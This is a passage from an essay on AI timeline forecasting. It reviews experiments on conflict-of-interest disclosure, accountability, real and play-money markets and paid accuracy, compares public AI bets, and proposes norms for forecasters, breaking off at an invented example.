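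| | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Estimators discounted the advice by about $3 more when they knew about the conflict, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. Disclosure therefore left the advisers with more money and the estimators with less.

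Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that a listener who has been warned has only himself to blame, which psychologists call moral licensing. For either reason, an investor who begins a forecast with "I own these shares, so discount what I say" may give a bolder date than he otherwise would.

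Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but followed it more, apparently because rejecting it would have looked like accusing the adviser of bias. The effect weakened when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. The pressure is therefore probably weaker for someone reading an essay at home than for a client or minister who meets the forecaster in person.

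Professional readers who learn of a financial interest may discount the work too much or not at all, and in two experiments disclosure did not help them tell good work from bad. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, some well designed and some poorly designed. The doctors trusted a trial less when its summary named a drug company as the funder, even if the trial was well designed. John and colleagues (2019) gave authors' declarations of interest to only some reviewers at a medical journal. Over about 3,000 reviews, the declarations made no detectable difference to the ratings.

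None of these experiments used a forecaster with a reputation to lose. The coin advisers were anonymous and never had to face the people they misled, whereas in 2028 Aschenbrenner and Amodei will still be answering for the dates they forecast. This accountability should restrain exaggeration somewhat, although it has not visibly restrained Elon Musk.

The most encouraging result is that disclosure can lead people to refuse a conflict of interest. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that would pay them for biased advice, more of them refused if they knew they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. In 2024, Epoch could have refused a contract that kept its sponsor's name secret. Employees paid in shares have less choice, but they can commit in advance to a schedule of sales so that they can't time a sale to follow a forecast.

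## Experiments on whether stakes change judgement and credibility

Tabarrok's case for betting is that people think harder when they have something to lose, and that listeners can therefore trust them more. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, but they have tested the second mostly indirectly, by studying how audiences react to confident people who turn out to be wrong.

### When answering to others improves thinking

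Psychologists have mostly studied a non-financial stake, accountability, in which a person expects to have to justify a judgement to someone else. In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

The effect of having to answer to others depends largely on timing and on the audience. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Because they can't guess what the audience wants to hear, they look for objections it might raise. If they know the audience's views, the easiest course is to agree. If they have already committed themselves in public, they concentrate on defending what they said and become more set in their position.

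Tetlock said in a 2017 interview with Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He called the kind that does "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

Public forecasters of AI rarely work under those conditions. By the time critics challenge them, they have usually published a date and know what their followers believe. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that a challenge at that point will often lead forecasters to defend the date better rather than make it more accurate. Entrants in forecasting tournaments are better placed, because they know from the start that they will be scored and have no public forecast to protect.

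### Judging forecasters on accuracy or on reasoning

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers warned American intelligence agencies in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) that accountability "is no panacea", and asked for field trials before anyone imposed more of it on analysts. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues reported such a trial in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast up to 137 political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June.

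The researchers told one group that it would be judged only on accuracy. They judged a second group only on its reasoning. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. A third group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and reasoning. A comparison group was not held accountable to anyone.

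The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. Lower scores are better, and on the version Chang and colleagues used, always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. The last column shows how often an explanation led a reader to change their forecast.

| Judged on | Brier score | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 | Not measured |
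| Reasoning only | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy only | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The largest difference, between the first row and the last, is also the least reliable, because the researchers recruited the comparison group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. That group had fewer entry requirements and received no training. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because untrained forecasters who were judged on accuracy did as well as trained ones, but the two groups may have attracted different kinds of people.

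The researchers did randomise the other three groups. Among those, the accuracy group did best, and its lead over the reasoning group was larger on questions that came later in the season. For individual forecasters, the difference was small and appeared on only one of two measures. The accuracy group also received scores about three times a month, while the reasoning group learned how events had turned out but saw no accuracy scores until the season ended. Some of the accuracy group's lead may therefore have come from feedback rather than the stakes.

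People judged on their reasoning wrote the more persuasive explanations. When a reader changed a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. This is encouraging for public argument, since forecasters who had to explain themselves passed on more useful information even though their own forecasts were slightly worse. But these readers were trained forecasters trying to get the answer right, and they saw neither the author's probability nor the author's name, whereas most people who read about AI timelines know who is speaking.

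### Real money and play money

If the risk of losing money sharpens judgement, a market where traders stake their own cash should forecast better than one that uses play money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared one market of each kind on the same 208 American football games in autumn 2003. TradeSports used real money, with an average of $7,530 traded per contract. NewsFutures used play money, which it gave free to every newcomer. The researchers recorded the last price before noon on the day of each game.

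TradeSports and NewsFutures were almost equally accurate. The average error, meaning the probability the market had given to the losing team, was 43.9 percentage points on TradeSports and 43.6 on NewsFutures. The researchers also entered each market's prices in a public prediction contest. According to the economist Christoph Siemroth, the two markets finished 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000, far ahead of most individuals.

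Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives the most influence to whoever is rich. On NewsFutures, traders could become rich only by predicting well. The best had multiplied their starting money up to 20,000 times, so their opinions moved prices most.

The richest NewsFutures traders could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and all traders could compete for rank. The study therefore compared the risk of loss with the hope of prizes and status, and did not test what happens when nothing is at stake. Its margin of error is also wide enough that either market could be better by about three percentage points. Football may be a special case too, because the news about each team is public and plentiful. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared real-money and play-money markets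 on other subjects as well, and found that real money was significantly more accurate for events outside sport. AI forecasts are more like those events than like football, so the finding that money makes no difference may not hold for them.

### Paying people for correct answers

Traders choose to take part and may care about accuracy even without money at stake. Economists have found that payment has larger effects on ordinary survey respondents, who otherwise have little reason to think before they answer.

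Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. Some received a flat fee of $2 at once and $4 a year later. Others received the $2 and a later bonus of $10 for an exactly right forecast, halved for each percentage point of error. The researchers set the amounts so that both groups could expect to earn about the same.

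The average forecast was 6.1% with the flat fee and 2.7% with the bonus, which was much closer to what professional forecasters expected. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the question and rounded less. They reported searching for information only slightly more, so the main change was probably that they thought before answering. Their individual answers still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 24 for the flat fee.

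Payment does not always matter. Drobot and colleagues cite studies in which it did not change what households said about recessions and unemployment. They also cite one in which professional forecasters did as well without it, perhaps because their reputations were already at stake. Well-known AI forecasters also have reputations at stake, so they are more like those professionals than like survey respondents earning $6.

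Payments can also reveal whether people mean what they say. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers even to questions of fact, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut this gap by more than half. When they also paid people to admit they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80%. Much of the disagreement had come from people who were cheering for their party, or who didn't know the answer and gave their party's.

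Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, extended this to forecasts. They gave the inflation survey to 1,000 people two months before the 2024 presidential election and to 1,017 people two months after the inauguration, about half of whom had also taken the first survey. Among those paid the flat fee, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% once Donald Trump was in office, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. The accuracy bonus shrank the gap between the parties by about 70%.

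Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the gap was cheap talk, meaning answers that people gave because they lost nothing by giving them. But the bonus also makes people pay attention, as the earlier experiment found, and careful people of both parties may converge because they have thought about the question, so some of that 70% may have come from sincere but careless answers. Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Rholes and Wabitsch cite a study by Peterson and Iyengar in which payment closed only a third of the gap on politicised facts. The political scientist Matthew Graham studied how Democrats and Republicans rated the economy after the same election and found that they mostly meant what they said, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

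The exception most relevant to AI concerns unfamiliar claims. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argue that people who can't easily check such a claim will sincerely believe whatever suits their side. Paying them to be accurate then changes little, because they are already trying to be. Forecasts of transformative AI are also unfamiliar and hard to check. The 2022 extinction tournament offered prizes, but its experts and superforecasters disagreed as much at the end as at the start. Stakes can remove posturing and carelessness, but the disagreement about AI among people who study it seems to be mostly sincere.

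### How audiences treat confidence and error

Forecasters who bet also hope to be believed, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a public bet makes an audience trust a forecaster more. Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same forecast with a large bet, a token bet or no bet attached, asking how much they believe the forecaster, then revealing the outcome and asking again.

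The closest evidence comes from experiments on confidence, since a bet is partly a display of confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a court case. People found confident witnesses more believable until a mistake came to light, apparently because they took confidence as a sign of knowledge. A mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been sure of it, and a hesitant witness who had made the same mistake could end up more credible. In a later study with two opposing witnesses to a car accident, Tenney and her colleagues found that people preferred the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy.

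Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, examined what happens when people can't easily find out whether a confident adviser is accurate. In their first study, participants saw how accurate their advisers had been, and gave low ratings to those who had been confident and wrong. In the second, information about accuracy was missing or cost money, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. Participants were also less willing to pay for the records of more confident advisers, even though those records most needed checking. This fits Marcus's complaint that reporters repeat Musk's dates without looking up his earlier ones.

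The way people express confidence also affects their credibility. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had participants assess possible advisers who showed confidence either in words or through their manner. Both kinds of overconfidence impressed people at first. After the results came out, people thought worse of advisers who had put their confidence into words, but still preferred those who had only looked and sounded sure to cautious ones. This advantage disappeared when the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

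These findings suggest that a bet will probably impress people at first, equally so whether the forecaster is right or wrong. Once the bet is settled, its written terms make it hard for the loser to deny having made a definite claim. A forecaster who cares only about influence over the next few years may therefore do better to sound certain on television without betting.

### What an accepted bet reveals

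Audiences may respond badly to bets, but a careful observer can still ask how much a bet should tell her. One example is a bet on US unemployment that Vasco Grilo, who had already bet against extinction, made in May 2025 with David Manheim, a superforecaster. Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice if unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*).

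The implied probability is 1,000/3,000, or one third, so presumably Manheim's probability was higher and Grilo's was lower. As with any accepted bet, the terms don't show by how much.

Manheim commented that the bet was "pretty close to fair" on his own estimate. He wrote that he had no large edge and was betting mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on the record. The bet alone implied only that his probability was above a third. Readers learned more from his comment, which placed it near a third.

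Another commenter, Dan_Keys, thought this was the wrong way to bet. He argued that people who regard betting as a virtue can be so eager to bet that they accept odds at which they expect to gain nothing, and onlookers then lose most of the benefit. A calculation supports him. Suppose an onlooker knows that neither man bets without an edge of at least 20 percentage points. If they bet at odds that imply a probability of one third, she can infer that Manheim's probability is at least about 53% and Grilo's is at most about 13%, a gap of at least 40 points. If both men will bet with almost no edge, their probabilities could be 34% and 33%, so she can't infer that they disagree much.

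Thomas Kwa, another commenter, thought the odds should have been three to one or better in Manheim's favour. Grilo had just offered Kwa two to one on the same question for 2029, which allowed AI two more years to replace workers, so he would presumably have been willing to give longer odds for 2027. Odds halfway between the two bettors' beliefs would have given each a worthwhile expected profit by his own estimate, and onlookers could have seen roughly where the midpoint between those beliefs lay.

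Publicity weakens the signal further. If a bettor stakes S to win W and values the attention, or the chance to go on record, at B, then she gains from betting when

p > (S − B)/(S + W)

If going on record was worth $300 to Manheim, he would gain at any probability of high unemployment above 23%. If it was worth $1,000, he would gain even if he thought high unemployment impossible. He also noted that the money would be worth more to him if he was right, which lowers the threshold further.

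Even a little publicity can outweigh small stakes. In 2013 Tyler Cowen bet Bryan Caplan that American unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next twenty years. Cowen would pay $10 if it did, and Caplan would pay $1 in 2033 if it didn't. Caplan reported on Econlib (2013) that these were the highest stakes Cowen would accept. If Cowen cared only about the money, he would have needed to be at least 91% confident to make the bet. If he also thought the bet worth $5 to him as a friendly gesture or a topic of conversation, he could sensibly have made it at 46%.

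A stake that is large for the person who risks it gives a stronger signal. If a dollar again matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich, a person with $1 million who bets $5,000 at even odds need be only slightly more than 50% confident. For a person whose whole wealth is $10,000, the bet makes sense only if

p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > 0

which requires p to be above 63%. The same $5,000 therefore says more about the poorer person's belief. Her refusal would say less, since she might believe the claim and still be unable to afford the risk.

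People also turn down bets they expect to profit from. Kwa had estimated a more than 25% chance that world energy use would rise by more than a quarter in a single year before 2035. Grilo suggested a bet of $12,000 against $4,000, odds that match a 25% chance. Kwa agreed that the bet looked profitable to him but didn't take it. He said that financial markets would probably offer better odds on something that unlikely, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion on the forum.

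Bets also cannot measure very small probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, argued that most effective altruists expect AGI far too soon, and in the discussion put its chance within ten years at well under 0.05%. Bouchard was willing in principle to bet on this, but worried that a judge might rule wrongly. If the judge has a 1% chance of declaring AGI by mistake, someone who puts the chance of AGI at 0.05% would expect to lose with a probability of about 1.05%, and someone who puts it at 0.5% would expect to lose with a probability of about 1.5%. Hardly any bet on offer would have odds that one of them would accept and the other would refuse.

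One forum member distrusted public bets because a bet brings status in communities that admire betting. The member would have had more confidence in a private bet disclosed only after it was settled. Secrecy removes the reward from publicity, but it would also let a person make ten bets and announce only the three he won. To prevent this, someone would have to record all ten in advance without revealing them.

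### Whether a lost bet should change a worldview

Cowen lost his bet when unemployment fell to 4.9% in January 2016, more than 17 years before the bet was due to end. Caplan praised him for betting at all, but also judged his thinking by the loss. On Econlib (2016), he wrote that Cowen's "extreme confidence was extremely out of place", and blamed the habit of reading too much into current events.

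This goes further than the evidence allows. Caplan inferred Cowen's extreme confidence from the odds, which are a poor guide to confidence when only $10 is at stake. Even if Cowen was 91% sure, people who are right 91% of the time still lose one bet in eleven. A single loss also can't show which of Cowen's beliefs was wrong. He might have misjudged the long-run health of the economy, or how many discouraged workers would stop looking for jobs and so drop out of the statistics. Caplan's long series of wins against many opponents supports the claim that he has sound habits much better than this one bet supports the claim that Cowen has bad ones.

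Bouchard's post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, started a similar argument about AI. Bouchard hoped that a crash in AI shares would make effective altruists search their souls, as many had after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Several readers objected. One said that share prices were a poor test of timelines, since the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash. Another held that a 10% chance of AGI was more than enough to justify the movement's work, even if most experts thought it unlikely. A third doubted that losing such a bet should lead to soul-searching, because people who disagree this deeply start from different assumptions about what counts as a reasonable belief, which one event won't resolve.

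Bouchard conceded that a crash wouldn't settle the question, and asked only that people look at it again with more open minds. A lost bet is a good occasion to do that. How much the loser should change her mind depends on how likely her worldview made the actual result. If the event doesn't occur, someone who called it nearly certain has much more to explain than someone who acted on a 10% chance.

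*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists "it will happen eventually" among the usual excuses for a failed forecast, and sometimes that excuse is fair. If 2027 passes without AGI, Scott Alexander, whose median is 2034, can reasonably still expect it later. A forecaster who had put 90% on 2027 can't, because he had left only 10% for all later years and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

For Manheim to win, unemployment would have to more than double from its average of 4.0% in 2024, the year before the bet. The bet uses the average for 2027, so a rise late in the year may not be enough. If the rate stayed at 4% until the end of June, it would have to average more than 12% for the rest of the year.

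Manheim would learn little about AI in particular from losing. He gave two reasons for his forecast, shorter AI timelines and pessimism about American economic policy, and low unemployment would count somewhat against both. He could also win if an ordinary recession, unrelated to AI, pushed unemployment above 8%. Grilo would then owe $2,000 but have no reason to revise his view that AI is a normal technology.

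### How far the results carry over to distant forecasts

None of these experiments involved forecasts of events decades away. The researchers took the football prices a few hours before each game. Questions in the tournaments that produced the superforecasters ran from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. The inflation forecasts were for one year ahead.

The effect of payment on effort is the most likely to carry over, at least for a few years, because people make the effort when they answer, not when they are paid. A $10 bonus changed answers even though it would arrive a year later. But the same bonus would presumably stop working if it were delayed long enough. Drobot and colleagues set their payments on the assumption that people value a dollar next year at 80 cents today. At that rate, $10 payable in twenty years is worth about 12 cents now,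 and a bonus paid then would have to be nearly $700 to match $10 next year. More patient forecasters would need less, but the sums in most AI bets are small for the people making them.

The benefits of feedback carry over much less well to long-range forecasts. Chang's accuracy group increased its lead as its members saw more of their scores, but a person forecasting AGI for 2045 will see no score on that question for almost twenty years. She can practise on questions about next year's benchmarks and revenues, which should at least teach her how often she is overconfident. It is unknown whether this practice also improves her forecast for 2045, and the extinction tournament's scores have not settled the question so far.

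The experiments on audiences may apply to distant forecasts more directly than any of the others. Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that confident advisers kept their influence when nobody could see how accurate they were. Participants in the laboratory could have bought the missing record of accuracy, but no such record exists yet for a forecast about 2045. Its readers can only compare the forecaster's confidence with how his earlier, shorter-term forecasts turned out.

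## What the cases share, where they differ, and the norms they support

Bets, scenarios, tournaments and disclosures all give readers something to check long before a forecast about 2045 can be judged. The table compares what readers have been able to check so far in the main cases.

| Case | Claim | Proxy | Cost of being wrong | Judge | Time to an answer | What an outsider learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
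| Simon and Ehrlich | Population growth makes resources scarce | Prices of five metals | $576 for Ehrlich | None needed | 10 years | Who won one decade |
| Kapor and Kurzweil | Machines reach human-level intelligence by 2029 | A long Turing test | $20,000, to charity | Three people picked by a committee | Up to 27 years | Both men's reasons, but no result yet |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Dangerous AI is not close | Seven milestones | $1,000 in all | None | 20 months, by concession | Some benchmarks were easier than they looked |
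| Yudkowsky and Christiano | How suddenly AI will transform the world | A Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | Reputation | None | 3½ years | Slightly more reason to trust Yudkowsky |
| Marcus and Brundage | AI does expert mental work by the end of 2027 | Ten tasks | $2,000 or $20,000, to charity | A panel, not yet chosen | 3 years | Brundage was very confident |
| Grilo and Colbourn | AI kills everyone by the end of 2027 | Whether Colbourn or an heir is alive | About €10,000 | None needed | 3 years 8 months | Little, since Colbourn also wanted publicity |
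| MacAskill's side and Moll's | Growth explodes by the end of 2033 | US GDP per person | $60,000 or $240,000 | An arbiter, not yet chosen | Up to 7½ years | Roughly which side of 20% each bettor is on |
| Barnett and Caplan | Growth explodes before 2043 | World output | $500 or $2,000, held in shares | None | Up to 19½ years | Less, since nobody knows what the shares will be worth |
| Marcus's offers to Musk | AI soon surpasses people | None agreed | Nothing | None | Never | Almost nothing about Musk's beliefs |
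| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence could arrive in 2027 | Benchmarks, revenue, polls | Reputation and small sums | Mostly its authors | 10 months for the first grades | How far events lagged, and why the dates moved |
| The 2022 extinction tournament | The risk of extinction by 2100 | Shorter-run questions | Prize money | The organisers | 3 years for 38 questions | Both groups underestimated AI progress |
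| Alexander's published probabilities | When AGI will arrive | None | Reputation | None | End of 2027 at the earliest | His odds, his reasons and whom he trusts |

The cases that have produced a result all used a proxy well short of transformation, such as metal prices, test scores or a medal. Economic output and human survival are much closer to what people disagree about, but no bet on either has paid out. This trade-off is hard to avoid because anything AI can do years before it transforms the economy is an imperfect test of whether it will.

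Outsiders have learned less from the wagers themselves than from what people wrote alongside them. Barnett and Besiroglu's $1,000 payment showed that they had lost, but Barnett's review of his own milestones showed which benchmarks were weak. Readers of *AI 2027* learned more from its authors' grades and explanations than from their $100 bets. Betting did make people specify their terms, but on balance the cases provide stronger support for rules about what forecasters publish than for a duty to bet.

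### Define the event and the date

A forecaster should specify what has to happen, by when, and which source will show it. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and three colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%. Sarma and colleagues also propose that forecasters specify which of three stages they mean: a company has AI with a given ability, people use it widely, or it measurably changes the economy or national security. Musk's forecast of AI "smarter than any one human" specifies neither the ability nor the stage.

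The definition must include the version of any test, and keeping it up to date takes work. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both the old and the new version of its time horizon. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A time horizon that doubled every 7 months on the old test would therefore seem to double every 5.8 months on the new one, although the AI had not improved any faster. (With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5.0 to 6.9 months.)

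Some researchers object that AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to be a single event. Sarma and colleagues argue that a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involves. That is a good reason to stop forecasting "AGI", but forecasters can still predict separate dates for several narrower events.

### Publish a distribution, and label the median and the mode

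Four numbers are usually enough: the date by which arrival is 10% likely, the median date, the most likely year, and the chance that the event never happens or comes too late to matter.

*AI 2027* shows what goes wrong when forecast dates aren't labelled. Astral Codex Ten announced it under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but newspapers still treated 2027 as the forecast. In August 2026 Lifland told AXRP that the authors had written what they thought most likely, and that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. The AI Futures Project also publishes a third kind of date, which its model produces when every input is set to its median. This date sometimes differs significantly from the median of all the simulations. A reader who confuses any two of these dates may think the forecasters have changed their minds when they haven't.

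Even a rough estimate of a 20% chance of AGI is more informative than "might", which could also mean 90%. If the same person gives many such estimates, readers can eventually see whether she is overconfident. However, four numbers don't fit in a headline, and critics can fairly call them falsely precise, since nobody can tell a 20% chance of AGI from a 25% one.

### Name near-term observations that would change your mind

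Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reassess, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

Anthropic's official forecast shows why forecasts need early signs that people can check. In March 2025 the company told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", at or above the level of Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, but it gave almost no earlier signs to watch for. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied them in late 2025. It defined powerful AI partly as AI that could carry on AI research without human help, assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and set July 2027 as the date by which the forecast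 would have clearly failed if such AI had not arrived. Working backwards, it estimated that if Anthropic was right, AI should be making research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. Redwood gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

Such signs are useful only if both sides agree how to measure them. By April 2026, Anthropic was ahead of this timetable by its staff's estimate of their speed-up, but far behind it by METR's.

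Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. A forecaster can avoid this problem by committing to change her probability instead of a policy. *Forecasting Tournaments* calls this a "reputational bet", in which opponents agree beforehand how far each will adjust their confidence after each possible result. Tetlock and his colleagues expect pressure on the losing side to build if it keeps losing in later rounds. This seems plausible for questions that resolve every few months, but the extinction tournament's experts and superforecasters have had few rounds so far.

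### Log every revision with its reason

The AI Futures Project's list of old forecasts is the best example of a log, and its gaps are a reason for forecasters to write one as they go. Lifland's median for AGI moved to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2035 by the middle of that year, but he later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why. Kokotajlo guessed his 2018 median of 2070 after the fact, from a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. Bettors can keep a log too. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* links to the dated posts in which Moll and MacAskill proposed the main clauses, so anyone can see who asked for each one.

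Keeping a log takes little time, but it gives hostile reporters a list of abandoned dates. It may also flatter people who revise constantly, because someone who changes her number every week will always have a recent one near the truth. Scoring every forecast for as long as it stood, as the American intelligence agencies' tournament did, corrects for this. Tetlock's team, which won that tournament, found that forecasters lost accuracy both by reacting too much to news and by reacting too little. The second was the bigger problem, so a log with no revisions should worry readers more than one with many.

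### Disclose money, employer and speech limits

Readers of a forecast should know what its author owns, when she can sell it, who pays her, and what she has promised not to say. OpenAI's exit agreements showed that a company can buy silence. The disclosure can be short. Costa states in a footnote that he received no outside funding and has no financial interest in the organisations he discusses.

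Disclosure should also cover tools and evidence. Sarma and colleagues disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their review. These companies have a stake in how soon people expect AGI. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, and readers can assess that judgement only because the review discloses the models' role. Costa found that 52 of the 71 measurements he examined came from a single METR programme. Two forecasters who rely on that programme do not provide independent evidence, even if they work separately.

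The rule requires people to give up some privacy, and it can backfire. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their incentive. Disclosure also gives opponents an excuse to dismiss an argument without answering it. But audiences would trust a forecaster even less if they discovered a hidden interest later, as Epoch AI learned with FrontierMath.

### Name a judge before betting

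A judge matters much more when a bet's terms include words like "Pulitzer-calibre" than when an official statistic decides it. Kapor and Kurzweil handled this well. According to *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test that the Long Now Foundation arranges can decide their bet. Barnett and Caplan agreed, in the terms on Bet On It, to call off their growth bet if either man dies, but they named nobody to rule on disputes.

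It takes effort to find a judge who will serve for ten or twenty years, and the judge may die or take a side. The bettors should name a successor, or an institution that will choose one. They might also worry that a judge with discretion makes the bet harder to price, since each side has to guess how she thinks. She can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand how she would rule on two or three borderline cases. Bettors who dislike her answers can then withdraw before risking anything.

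### Publish losses as prominently as wins

When Long Bets began, Wired complained that people remember only the few predictions that come true, because the people who made them want the credit. Barnett and Besiroglu instead added four updates, including both concessions, to the top of their original offer, so anyone who finds it today sees first that they lost.

This rule is embarrassing to follow, and it may keep some people from forecasting at all. In his early study, Tetlock had to promise experts anonymity to get them to take part. Prominent losses can also mislead readers, as any list of famous failures does, so a forecaster should publish all her forecasts with the probability she gave each one.

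### For journalists: print the earlier date beside the new one

A reporter who covered Musk's latest forecast could have written these two sentences after a quick search: "In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. He now says it will do all digital work at a superhuman level by the end of 2027."

The old date must be the same kind of date as the new one, which several newspapers got wrong with Kokotajlo.

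Forecasters could reasonably object that the practice would punish honesty, because those who publish the most dates would look the least reliable. Reporters can limit the harm by including the reason for the change and asking how the forecaster's probability for one fixed year has moved. The objection carries less weight from a forecaster who can provide neither.

### Objections to the norms as a whole

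A duty to bet would favour the rich. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Its writer had given up a well-paid job as a machine-learning engineer to work on AI safety, and offered long odds because they could not afford an impressive stake. But those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% confident. A person of modest means who puts the chance at 60% could not offer them without expecting to lose money.

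A duty to bet would also favour people with extreme views and a taste for public contests. A commenter with a moderate view under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* expected never to find an opponent, because people on either side would rather bet with each other. These are good reasons not to treat betting as a duty, but they have less force against the other norms, which take time instead of money, and a forecaster's wealth doesn't affect their score under a scoring rule.

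Time is scarce too, though. Costa wants every dated forecast to report six things:

1. the exact target
2. the test, its version and how it links to earlier versions
3. the AI model, its tools and its computing budget
4. the data behind the trend, including what is missing
5. how far the sources depend on one another
6. a plan, fixed in advance, for checking the method against past results

A research institute can do all this, but someone thinking aloud on a forum can't. Barnett made a similar point when critics complained that he had given no argument for his bet. He replied that requiring one would add hours of work to every bet and discourage people from betting. It is reasonable to ask more of forecasters who influence governments or share prices than of other forecasters.

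Precise claims can also crowd out important vague ones. No agency publishes a statistic on whether people are losing control of AI, so forecasters may predict benchmark scores instead. Precision can bias dates too. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites' dates for AGI are probably too early, because the sites have to choose targets narrow enough to check, and narrow targets are easier to reach. They also note that science fiction explored ubiquitous social media long before it existed, and no scoring rule would have rewarded that. The norms should therefore leave room for speculation that its author labels as such, and apply once she attaches a date or says that something *will* happen.

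The most serious worry is that penalties for error will deter people from giving early warnings. The 2022 post that provoked Barnett and Besiroglu's bet gave dangerous AI a probability above 30%. In the discussion that followed their challenge, its writer retracted the post, calling it unconstructive. Barnett conceded his side of the bet eleven months later. One commenter had complained that people with long timelines can offer bets calmly, while those raising an alarm look desperate. This is a single case, and Barnett's concession does not prove the warning right, but the episode shows how a challenge can embarrass people whose position later looks stronger.

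Scoring rules only partly solve this. A 30% warning incurs a Brier penalty of just 0.09 if nothing happens, so an honest warner loses little from one false alarm. But people who say nothing are never penalised, even if the disaster comes. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, praised tournaments for leaving debaters fewer escape clauses, but people can still avoid being scored by not entering. Organisers could prevent entrants from avoiding penalties through silence by scoring each skipped question as a 50% forecast. Outside tournaments, readers can at least compare a mistaken warner with everyone who had the chance to give a number, rather than with a perfect record.

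### A vague prediction, rewritten

Suppose that Nadia Roth, an invented founder of a company that sells AI software to law firms, tells an interviewer: "AI is going to gut office work in the next few years, and hardly anyone is ready." A version that meets the norms might read:

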